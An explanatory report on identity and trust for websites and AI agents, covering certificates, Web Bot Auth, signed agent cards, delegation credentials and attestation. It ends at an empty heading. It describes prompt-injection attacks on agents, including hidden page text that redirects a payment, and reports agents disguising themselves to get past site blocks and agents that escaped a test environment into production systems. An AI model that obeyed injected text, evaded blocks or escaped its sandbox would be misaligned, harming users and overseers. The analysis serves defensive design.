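Certificate Transparency makes it much harder to use a false certificate secretly. Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a near-final version, the precertificate, to public logs. The logs return signed timestamps, and major browsers refuse new certificates that lack them. Log operators can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without detection, because others can check the log's cryptographic record for changes.

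An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would therefore have to record a false Google certificate in a public log, where Google could find it, or browsers would reject it. An authority can still issue the false certificate, and somebody has to check the logs to discover it. Google can watch the logs constantly, but a small glove importer may not know that they exist.

### How browser makers remove authorities

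Chrome's policy for its root list resembles the break-even rule. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list. In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would no longer trust new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and NetLock in Hungary by default. The change began with Chrome 139 and applied to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*. This gave site owners time to switch, unlike DigiNotar's customers, who had lost their certificates suddenly.

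A browser can remove a root certificate for reasons other than punishing the authority that owns it. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) announced that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on 1 July 2026 because Google requires certificate authorities to use separate roots for website certificates. Certificates issued from those roots before that date remained valid until they expired.

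The threat of removal deters certificate authorities partly because they can't easily start over under a new name. A disgraced authority that tried would need fresh audits and would have to apply to the browser makers again. A dishonest shop, by contrast, can register a new domain and get a free certificate within minutes.

### Shorter lifetimes

A certificate can become misleading even if the authority issued it correctly. If the importer sells the domain brightgloves.example, the importer may still hold a valid certificate for it. The authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers may not find out. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes status checks that slow down page loading, fail to get an answer or return incomplete information. Authorities also don't always revoke certificates on time.

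The Forum therefore decided to make certificates expire sooner. The proposal passed in April 2025 with the support of 25 authorities and all four browser makers that voted. Nobody opposed it, but five authorities abstained. Helme reports in *Shorter certificates are coming* that one abstainer objected to the 47-day limit as too drastic.

The new rules also limit how long an authority can reuse an earlier check that the applicant controlled the domain.

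| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check at issue | Maximum age of the check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

In December 2026, a visitor may therefore rely on evidence of domain control that is more than a year old. The shorter periods will reduce the harm from stolen keys and changes of ownership. They won't do much about a dishonest shop that keeps its domain, because its software can renew the certificate automatically.

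### Accepting a key at first contact

System administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers, usually without a central authority. On the first connection, the SSH program displays a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the computer's public key, and asks whether to continue. If the administrator agrees, the program stores the key. It displays a prominent warning if the same computer later presents a different key.

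Under this default, a program accepts a stranger once and then checks that it is dealing with the same stranger each time after that. This fails if an attacker intercepts the first connection, because the program then stores the attacker's key. The administrator can prevent this by getting the correct fingerprint another way, such as by phone, but many people accept whatever fingerprint they are shown. An attacker who intercepts only the first connection risks discovery, since the real computer's key will cause a warning next time.

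Honest changes cause the same warning. An administrator who has seen it after several routine replacements may ignore it during a real attack.

This method would show the glove buyer that today's seller holds the same key as the seller who delivered last month. The buyer could then build up a record without knowing the seller's legal name. But the method does nothing against identity laundering, so a stored key alone is no reason to prepay $50.

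### Asking acquaintances to vouch for a key

PGP, an encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in 1991, relies on a "web of trust", in which users vouch for one another's public keys by signing them. Suppose Alice meets Bob, checks his identity and signs his key. If Carol already has Alice's key and trusts her to check carefully, Carol can accept Bob's key.

Each user chooses whose signatures to count. GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, traditionally accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it. A stranger with no connection to the user's acquaintances remains unverified, whether that stranger is an honest newcomer or a fake identity.

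The web of trust was too much work for most people, who had to meet, compare key fingerprints and judge how carefully their acquaintances checked other people. Three partly trusted signers might also be one party using three names.

Another weakness was that the public servers distributing PGP keys let anyone attach signatures to somebody else's key. In 2019, attackers added tens of thousands of signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, and loading those keys could make GnuPG unusable. GnuPG then began ignoring signatures from these servers by default, which made the web of trust harder to use.

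### A certificate for an AI agent

If an AI agent presented a certificate for brightgloves.example and proved that it held the private key, the buyer would know that an authority had linked that key to the domain. The buyer could also detect any changes to the agent's messages in transit. An organisation or extended validation (EV) certificate would also name a company that the buyer could look up, complain to or sue, though few dental practices would sue a foreign importer over $50.

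The certificate wouldn't show that the agent was honest, or that its principal had approved this offer. It also wouldn't reveal a hijacking. An attacker who tricks the agent with a malicious message doesn't need to steal its key, because the agent will sign the attacker's requests itself. If the importer gave the same key to a hundred copies of the agent, the buyer couldn't tell which copy had sent an offer. Giving each copy its own key would solve this and let the importer cut off one hijacked copy without stopping the rest.

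Website certificates also cover only some of an agent's work. They authenticate the server that receives a connection, but an agent that contacts a shop's website is the client that starts it. Some public website certificates have also worked for clients, but SwissSign, a Swiss certificate authority, says they will lose that use by 15 March 2027. An agent that contacts strangers will therefore need a certificate from a different system, or another way to sign its requests so that receivers can check them.

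## How do websites treat crawlers and agents they do not recognise?

Most public websites let software read their pages without identifying itself. Since 1994, sites have set limits mainly through robots.txt, a plain text file that lists the pages they want crawlers to avoid. A crawler is a program that fetches large numbers of pages, for example to build a search index. The glove importer could use the file to ask a crawler called PriceBot to stay out of its whole shop and all other crawlers to stay out of its customers' account pages.

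A polite crawler first fetches the site's robots.txt file and obeys the rules that apply to its name. But the importer's server doesn't enforce the file, and will send its price list to PriceBot just as it would to anyone else. The IETF's 2022 standard for robots.txt states that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

Search engines had good reason to obey robots.txt anyway, because they needed sites' cooperation and sites wanted the visitors they sent. AI companies have less to offer sites if their users read an answer and never visit. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. These figures miss any crawler that successfully poses as a person, because sites can count only the bots they recognise.

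Sites have also begun to use robots.txt against software that isn't really crawling. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added rules against two OpenAI programs. One builds a search index, and the other, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI's economists estimated that these programs help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that the rules aren't legally binding and the bots can ignore them.

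### Checking a visitor's name and address

A site must be able to tell which visitor is PriceBot to enforce its rules. Web requests normally include a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the software sending the request. The sender writes this line, so PriceBot's header can name Google's crawler or an ordinary Chrome browser instead.

Some agents have an innocent reason to give a browser's name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and need to identify itself as Chromium in its User-Agent header so that pages display properly. It then can't use that header to tell the site that it is an agent.

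The internet address that a request comes from is harder to fake, because the site's reply goes to that address. If a visitor claims to be Google's crawler, the importer's server can look up the name registered for the visitor's address (a reverse DNS lookup) and check that it belongs to one of Google's domains. The server then looks up that name to check that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can register any name for it, including one of Google's, but only Google can make its own domain point back to the address. Some operators publish a list of their crawlers' addresses instead, which saves the site the lookups.

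Both methods work best for large companies with their own addresses. A small operator usually rents machines from a cloud company, which publishes the addresses as its own. Meunier and Major note that little then connects those addresses to the operator. Buying a block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An agent could instead agree on a password with each site, but this is impractical for more than a few sites.

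An address is even less useful when an agent runs on its user's own computer. If the dental practice's agent works inside a browser at the reception desk, its requests come from the same address as the receptionist's.

### How an agent signs its requests

A website's certificate doesn't identify the agents that visit the site. Web Bot Auth, a system that an IETF working group is developing, addresses this by having an agent's operator publish its keys on its own website. That website's certificate shows that the keys came from the operator's domain. The group's draft of 1 September 2026, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, may still change before it becomes a standard.

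Suppose the dental practice rents its buying agent from a company that owns clinicbuyer.example, and the agent wants to read a price at brightgloves.example.

1. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting and the address of its key directory. The signature also covers its own creation and expiry times, a fingerprint of the key and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature.
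3. The agent sends its request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address.
4. The shop checks whether it already has this key on file for this directory. If not, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks out the key with the matching fingerprint.
5. The shop uses the public key to check the signature, and makes sure that it hasn't expired.

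If everything matches, the shop can use the directory's address as the agent's identifier. It can then record, limit or block the agent's visits, and it will recognise the agent next time even if the company has replaced its keys. The company doesn't need to contact the shop beforehand or ask anyone for approval.

The check can also be inconclusive, for example if the directory is offline or does not contain the key. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified and to distinguish it from one with an incorrect signature. An unverified request should go through whatever checks the site used before.

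A careless programmer can make the fourth step insecure by filing keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker could first visit a shop under its own name, so that the shop fetches the attacker's directory and stores the attacker's key. The attacker could then send a second request that names clinicbuyer.example's directory but is signed with the attacker's key. The shop would find the key in its files, confirm the signature and blame clinicbuyer.example for whatever the attacker does. The company couldn't detect this, because the shop would never contact the company's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to file each key together with the directory it came from.

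### Copied requests and stolen keys

When an agent signs only the minimum in a request to an online shop, its signature covers the shop's domain name but not the particular page. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same shop. For example, a thief could attach a signature made for reading a price to an order for 500 cartons. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and encourage agents to also sign the page's address and the type of request. To protect the content of an order form, the agent has to add a digest, a short code calculated from the content, and sign that too.

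If someone steals the private key itself, the company can only remove the key from its directory and publish a new one. Sites that have stored the old key will keep accepting it until they refresh their copy. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for a day. Sites shouldn't discard their copies just because a directory is offline, since an outage at one company would then make all its agents unverifiable.

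Like a DKIM signature on an email, a Web Bot Auth signature stays with the request when another service forwards it, provided that the service doesn't change the signed parts. When an agent uses a remote browser, which runs on another company's servers, the agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the website can check both signatures. The browser's signature shows that the browser forwarded the agent's request, but not that the agent gave it permission to.

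### What a signature, or the lack of one, shows about an agent

Meunier and Major openly acknowledge that a valid signature proves little. It shows that somebody with a key from a certain directory signed the request, but not who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether it has permission to do what it is asking. An operator can also abandon one directory and set up another, so the system does nothing to stop identity laundering. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

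They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is trying to hide. In their view, the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

This is right as long as few honest visitors sign. If 5% of honest visitors and 1% of dishonest ones signed their requests, a missing signature would multiply the odds of dishonesty by only 1.04 (0.99/0.95). But experience with email suggests that this could change for visitors a site already knows to be agents. If 60% of honest agents and only 10% of dishonest ones signed, a missing signature would multiply the odds by 2.25. People using ordinary browsers will presumably never sign, so a site would still have to establish that a visitor is an agent before treating a missing signature as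 evidence of dishonesty.

### New defaults for AI crawlers and agents

In July 2025, Cloudflare began asking the owner of each new site on its network whether to admit AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. Previously, owners had to opt out of AI crawling. Requests pass through Cloudflare before they reach the site, so it can refuse them, which robots.txt cannot do.

The new default applied mainly to crawlers that Cloudflare could recognise, including those that well-known companies ran under their real names. Cloudflare objected to these crawlers because they took content without permission or payment.

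Companies that sell bot protection also set defaults for agents that act for users. One of them, HUMAN Security, gives each AI agent one of three trust levels, which affect what the agent may do on customers' sites. Its *About Agent Trust Levels* describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Trust level | Which agents get it |
|---|---|
| **High** | Agents that HUMAN can verify with a cryptographic key on every request. A clean record and consistent self-identification also help |
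| **Medium** | All agents by default. Those that declare themselves in some other way, but don't sign, usually stay here |
| **Low** | Agents that never declare themselves or do so inconsistently, that others can easily impersonate, that have a record of abuse, or that few people use |

HUMAN gives ChatGPT as an example of an agent that publishes its key. HUMAN may demote a verified agent that keeps misbehaving, so a signature doesn't permanently guarantee a high level of trust. This is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could get the best treatment by publishing its own key.

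HUMAN's treatment of undeclared agents doesn't contradict Meunier and Major's warning about missing signatures. HUMAN can assign a level to an agent only if it has somehow recognised it, so it is penalising software that it knows to be an agent but that doesn't declare itself as one. That is a better reason for distrust than a missing signature from an unknown visitor.

An agent that HUMAN fails to recognise may do better than an honest one, because the site will treat it as a person. HUMAN acknowledges that it sometimes mistakes unsigned agents for people. Suppose an agent's operator values access as a person at 1, access at the medium level at 0.6 and access at the low level at 0.1. If the site detects hidden agents with probability d, hiding is worth

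(1 − d) + 0.1d = 1 − 0.9d,

which is more than 0.6 whenever d is below about 0.44. The site can therefore encourage agents to declare themselves either by getting better at detection or by treating declared agents better. If it refuses all declared agents, declaring is worth nothing, and an operator that cares only about access will hide however good the detection is.

### Cloudflare's complaint against Perplexity

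In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked it. Cloudflare registered several new domains that no search engine had listed, banned all bots from them in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described their contents in detail.

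According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived labelled as Chrome on a Mac. They came from changing addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the hidden traffic.

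Perplexity replied that it isn't crawling when it fetches a page to answer a user's question. It argued that an assistant doing this acts for the user, much as a browser does, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. It also accused Cloudflare of a basic mistake, saying that the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, a remote browser service with many customers, and that Perplexity's own use of the service was below 45,000 requests a day.

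Cloudflare's test sites are stronger evidence than its estimate of 3 to 6 million requests, because hardly anyone else knew the sites existed. The estimate depends on attributing anonymous traffic to one company, which is difficult when a remote browser is involved. Separate signatures from the agent and the browser service would have helped to show who sent the requests.

Perplexity's distinction between crawling and acting for a user is reasonable, since someone who asks an assistant to read a page puts about as much load on the site as someone who opens it in a browser. But the distinction only explains why an assistant might ignore robots.txt, and doesn't justify the assistant identifying itself as a browser after the site has blocked it under its own name.

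### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's next dispute was over its browser, Comet, which includes an assistant that can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's own account. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

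To Amazon, an agent using a customer's browser can look like the customer. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, explains that an agent that shares the browser's passwords and cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) is "basically the user" as far as a site can tell. An agent that shares none of them is an unknown visitor and can't buy anything from the user's account.

SCC Online reports that, before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents openly and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued within days. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleged Comet sent the same User-Agent line as Chrome. Insurance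 Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon also claimed the agent put customers' data at risk.

Perplexity called Amazon's letter "an aggressive legal threat", according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Perplexity argued an agent has the same permissions as its user. By that argument, if a dentist may buy gloves on Amazon, so may software the dentist has told to buy them.

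Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that a district court order dated 9 March temporarily barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

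On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the computer fraud law, which punishes people who gain access without authorization, applies to such agents. The judges regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person", and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

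The ruling therefore depended on who was using Amazon's computers, not on whether Comet should have identified itself. The judges stressed that they were not creating general rules for agents, and that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now take legal action against the users instead. He also says that a company that does more to help its users might count as the one gaining access, but that nobody knows how much help that would take.

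Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. The new complaint relied more on contract law and also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Around the same time, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, and showed its users a message saying that unauthorized agents violate the conditions customers have accepted.

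Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon still blocked Muse, so a large store can evidently detect at least some agents that don't identify themselves. A small shop like the glove importer's would probably find this much harder.

### Do identity checks create gatekeepers?

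Amazon wants agents to say that they are agents and to leave if it refuses them. The first demand is fairly modest, and is separate from whether agents should have to reveal whom they act for. The second is more concerning because Amazon sells its own shopping assistant, Rufus. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads.

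Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison best fits an agent that gathers many customers and steers them between stores. An agent that buys the exact carton of gloves its user asked for is more like an employee sent on an errand. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which may be a loss to Amazon, and perhaps to some customers, but has no bearing on whether an agent is safe.

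A right of refusal would also affect software other than shopping agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity together with the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that use volunteers' accounts. If platforms could use computer fraud law against every unapproved tool, they could use it against these journalists and researchers.

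Web Bot Auth needs no gatekeeper to issue keys, since anybody with a website can publish one. But a site still has to decide which keys to trust, and many sites will leave this to a company such as Cloudflare or HUMAN. HUMAN's rules could create the same problem for new agents that small mail servers have with Gmail. The rules list a lack of market adoption as one reason for a low trust level, yet a new agent will struggle to attract users if sites restrict it for having too few.

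Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one individual, because sites could use them to track that person. A company with a million users can sign all their requests with a shared key that does not identify any single user. Someone who runs their own agent at home would be the only user of their key, so they must either accept the risk of being tracked or send unsigned requests, which sites may refuse.

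Sites need to control load, but they can do so without identifying every visitor. The importer's shop could limit the total requests it accepts from unrecognised software. It shouldn't rely on a separate limit for each identifier, because one operator can set up a thousand key directories. But under a shared limit, one crawler that sends too many requests can use up the whole allowance and shut out honest agents. An honest agent can avoid this by signing its requests and earning its own allowance, which gives it a reason to identify itself even if nobody forces it to.

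Controlling how an operator uses the content is harder, because a signature can't stop it from training a model on pages it fetched to answer a question. But the draft lets an agent add a signed statement of its purpose, which would give the site evidence if the operator later used the pages for something else.

Sites seem justified in limiting unidentified software and in asking for identification before an agent uses a customer's account, where a mistake can cost money. They have a weaker case for demanding identification from an agent that reads a few public pages at human speed. The objection that sites act as gatekeepers is strongest when a site demands identification and then refuses every agent that competes with its own. A better signature can't solve that problem, because the site already knows which agents it is refusing.

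## What can an AI agent prove about itself to another agent?

A signed web request shows which domain's key an agent used. An agent about to pay another agent or share data with it usually needs to know more. Suppose the glove importer now runs a sales agent, and the dental practice's buying agent is considering an order. The sales agent might claim that it belongs to brightgloves.example, that the importer allows it to sell at this price, that it runs a certain model with certain instructions, and that it has delivered reliably before. Each claim needs different evidence, and control of the domain is by far the easiest to prove.

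King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) write that existing agent protocols often secure the connection but lack a consistent way to check identity and delegated authority between organisations. In March 2026 they proposed a framework to the IETF in a draft titled *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, which was due to expire in September.

### Control of a name

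The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for requests between agents. An agent that accepts requests must publish an agent card, a file that lists its name, its skills, the address where it receives requests and the credentials it requires from callers. The card is usually at a standard location on the agent's website.

An unsigned card is only the agent's own description of itself. If the buyer fetches it directly from brightgloves.example, the site's certificate at least shows it came from that domain. But the buyer may instead find the card in a catalogue. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address for requests. A buyer that relied on the copy would send its order to the attacker.

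A signature can prevent this. The importer converts the card to a standard format, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and signs the result with its private key. It attaches the signature, the key's name and, optionally, an address where others can find the public key. The buyer converts the card the same way and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address for requests, the check fails.

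However, an attacker can remove the importer's signature, sign the altered card with its own key and add the address of that key. The new signature is valid, so the buyer also has to check that the key belongs to the importer. Ghumare warns that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish whose card it is. Even an authentic card can contain text meant to hijack the model that reads it, because a signer can sign any text.

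The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing cards optional but recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A card describes only the agent that receives requests, so if the sales agent contacts the buyer first, it doesn't need one. It must still present the credentials that the buyer's card requires, which it has to obtain separately.

According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, this usually means registering each agent with each partner in advance. A draft IETF standard would let an agent use a web address as its identifier and publish its key there, so a receiver could check the agent without registering it first. Like Web Bot Auth, this would show control of a domain. The Model Context Protocol already recommends this method when the parties have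 no prior registration.

AGNTCY also offers an Agent Badge, a signed credential that can contain an agent's card. An organisation can base the agent's identity on the login provider it already uses, such as Okta, or issue the identity itself. AGNTCY cautions that verifying a badge shows where it came from, and that the receiver must decide separately whether to trust the issuer. A dishonest seller could therefore present a valid badge it issued to itself.

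### The Agent Name Service

In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed a shared identity system based on domain names, with a directory in which certificates would establish agents' identities. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard.

Feedbagel's *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service (ANS) to tie AI agent identity* describes how ANS works. An agent's operator proves control of a domain through ACME, an automated procedure many websites use to get certificates. A registration authority then issues a pair of certificates and records changes in the agent's status in a log that allows additions but no deletions. Other agents check the certificates and can also consult the log. In a Linux Foundation announcement, a GoDaddy vice president explained that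 a separate project, DNS-AID, helps agents find one another, and ANS adds verification.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to ANS and promotes it. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, Sine (2026), gives the example of a company that uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend that supplier's products. Sine says ANS would let the company check who operates the agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether either has changed.

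How useful that would be depends on what the operator registers and who checks it. A supplier could influence the agent's recommendations by changing the product data it reads, without changing its software. The customer can see in the log which version the operator registered, but needs separate evidence that the machine answering its requests is running that version.

### Permission from a principal

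A delegation credential is a signed statement of what a principal allows an agent to do. MolTrust, a Zurich company, calls its version an Agent Authorization Envelope. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), by MolTrust's founder, gives a sample in which a bank issues an envelope to a shopping agent.

The agent may use one shop's order pages but not its administration pages. It may spend up to 250,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, per transaction. It can make 20 requests an hour between 08:00 and 20:00 Zurich time. It can make them only to parties with a trust score of at least 60, and it can't delegate its permission to another agent. The envelope is valid from 1 June to 1 September 2026, unless the bank revokes it sooner.

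When the agent places an order, the shop would check the envelope roughly as follows.

1. It uses the bank's public key to check the signature, which would fail if anyone had raised the spending limit.
2. It makes the agent prove that it holds the private key for the identifier named in the envelope, as a browser does with a website's certificate.
3. It checks the dates and asks the revocation address whether the bank has cancelled the permission. If nobody answers, MolTrust's design requires the shop to treat the check as failed.
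4. It compares the order with the rules. Anything the envelope doesn't allow is forbidden, and a prohibition overrides a permission.

The bank vouches for the permission, so the shop must know which bank the issuer's identifier belongs to. A stranger could create an identifier, call itself a bank and issue its own agent a technically valid envelope. The limits may also be too loose to protect anyone. Under the sample's rules, a hijacked agent could make twenty transactions of 250,000 USDC in an hour, spending 5 million in total.

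The sample envelope isn't tied to a particular purchase, so the agent keeps its permission for three months. AGNTCY argues for permissions that cover a single task, partly because of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents pursued a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. They exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AGNTCY's narrower sample credential would let one agent restart one named service during one task, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such credentials yet.

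A2A leaves most of these decisions to the receiver. An agent can pause a task and ask for authorization, and other agents can pass the request along until it reaches a person. But the protocol by design doesn't define what an approval permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the dentist approves a $5,000 order, the agents can't assume the approval covers the next order in the same task unless another rule allows it.

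An A2A request has no standard field that names the operation the caller wants. The receiver has to infer the operation from ordinary text, which makes it harder to compare the request with a list of permitted actions. AGNTCY suggests letting callers declare the operation, but only to narrow their existing permissions. Otherwise, an agent could gain permission for an operation by declaring it.

### The model and its instructions

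Remote attestation lets one computer show another what software it is running. The first computer calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it, and the second compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. In stronger forms, special hardware protects the fingerprint calculation and the signing key, so the computer's owner can't easily falsify the report.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies this idea to agents. An agent's organisation records the approved model and tools, along with a fingerprint of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). The computer running the agent sends a signed report of its current setup with each request, and the receiver compares that report with the record.

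They tested the approach in a simulated federation of eight organisations, using five fairly old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. With attestation, the system stopped every attempt to secretly replace an agent's model, compared with none without it. Attestation also raised the share of altered system prompts that the system stopped from 27% to 100%, and the share of altered tools from 81% to 100%.

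These results provide little evidence about checking a stranger's agent. In the simulation, the check ran inside the same program as the agents and covered the agent receiving the request, not the outsider sending it. Nguyen and Husain have released a package that checks callers, but did not use it in these experiments. The package relies on the caller's computer to report its setup accurately, so a dishonest operator could report the approved setup while running a different one. Special hardware would make this harder, but they haven't implemented it.

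An accurate report doesn't prove good intentions either. If the importer approves a prompt that tells its agent to collect prepayments and never ship anything, the fingerprint will still match. The buyer can't read the instructions because it sees only the fingerprint.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent that has an approved model and prompt, because attestation measures the agent's setup, not the messages and web pages it reads later. Suppose a supplier's page contains hidden instructions for the practice's agent to send its next payment to a different account. If the agent obeys, its model, tools and system prompt are still the approved ones, so its next attestation report will be correct.

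The simulation found the same weakness. Its models stopped 51% of these prompt injection attacks with no defences and 52% with all of them. Two models stopped none of the attacks, while another stopped 93%. Reliable information about which model an unidentified agent runs could therefore help a receiver estimate how easily others might hijack that agent, if someone had tested the model recently.

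### Past conduct

An agent can't prove its past conduct on its own, because its record is only as credible as the people or organisations that contributed to it. In MolTrust's system, both parties sign a record of each deal, and a blockchain stores evidence that nobody has changed it. This stops one party from inventing a deal with an honest partner, but someone who runs two agents can still sign for both. Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries have the same problem.

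A known organisation could also calculate a score for the agent. AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents, would use signed scores between 0 and 1. In *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, Hood (2026) compares the scorers to credit bureaus and invites companies such as Experian to start rating agents. Each scorer would choose its own formula. Receivers would disregard scores from organisations they don't recognise and require more recent scores for riskier actions. Hood recommends that scores be at most 24 hours old for reading information and 30 seconds old for purchases.

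A recently calculated score can still leave out recent fraud if the victims haven't complained yet. Hood would also give new agents scores between 0.40 and 0.60, while his example of a verified agent with a poor history has a score of 0.30. That agent could get a higher score by returning under a new identity.

Zhang and colleagues propose linking an agent's identity to its code and to a responsible user. If the link is reliable, an agent can't escape its record by registering again. They have built a prototype of the identity checks and simulated the reputation system, but they haven't tested the two together in a working market.

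An organisation can also keep its own record of what its agents did. ATI signs each entry and links it to the one before, so an auditor can detect changes to earlier entries. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether someone has deleted the latest entries, and anyone with the organisation's signing key could rewrite the whole log. A stranger should therefore give such a log little weight unless an outside party has kept a copy.

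### What happens to an agent with no credentials?

AGTP and ATI have different defaults for an agent that can't prove anything. Hood divides agents into three tiers. Tier 1 agents have passed an identity check, such as proving control of a domain. Tier 2 agents may state which organisation they belong to, but nobody has verified the claim. Tier 3 is for experiments and must not be used in live systems.

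If an agent's documents don't state its tier or how anyone verified it, an AGTP server must assign it to Tier 2 and attach a warning. Without a special certificate, the agent can get permission only to query documents and knowledge, not to make purchases or delegate work between organisations. An agent that gives no identity therefore gets the same treatment as one that gives an unproven name.

Under the draft, servers should state an agent's tier in each response, and receivers may act on that statement without consulting the agent's identity document. This is a weakness because a dishonest server could label its agent Tier 1. A receiver should therefore check the evidence itself before allowing anything risky.

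ATI refuses any request that isn't signed with a key, before the receiving agent's model reads it. It also refuses a signed request if the sender's certificate doesn't come from an organisation in the federation. An honest importer with a valid key would still be refused if its organisation had not joined.

In the simulation, the attacker without credentials asked for a student's grades. The models' own refusals stopped 20% of these attempts, and requiring a key stopped all of them. Normal tasks succeeded 92% of the time with ATI's defences and 91% without them. But those tasks came from agents with credentials, so the comparison doesn't show how much useful business a receiver would lose by refusing honest agents without them.

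For the glove seller, AGTP's default would allow a limited enquiry but no sale, while ATI's would block both. AGTP's default is more useful for public information such as prices. ATI's default is safer for an agent that holds private records, since an unknown sender can't hijack a model that never reads the message.

### Comparing the evidence

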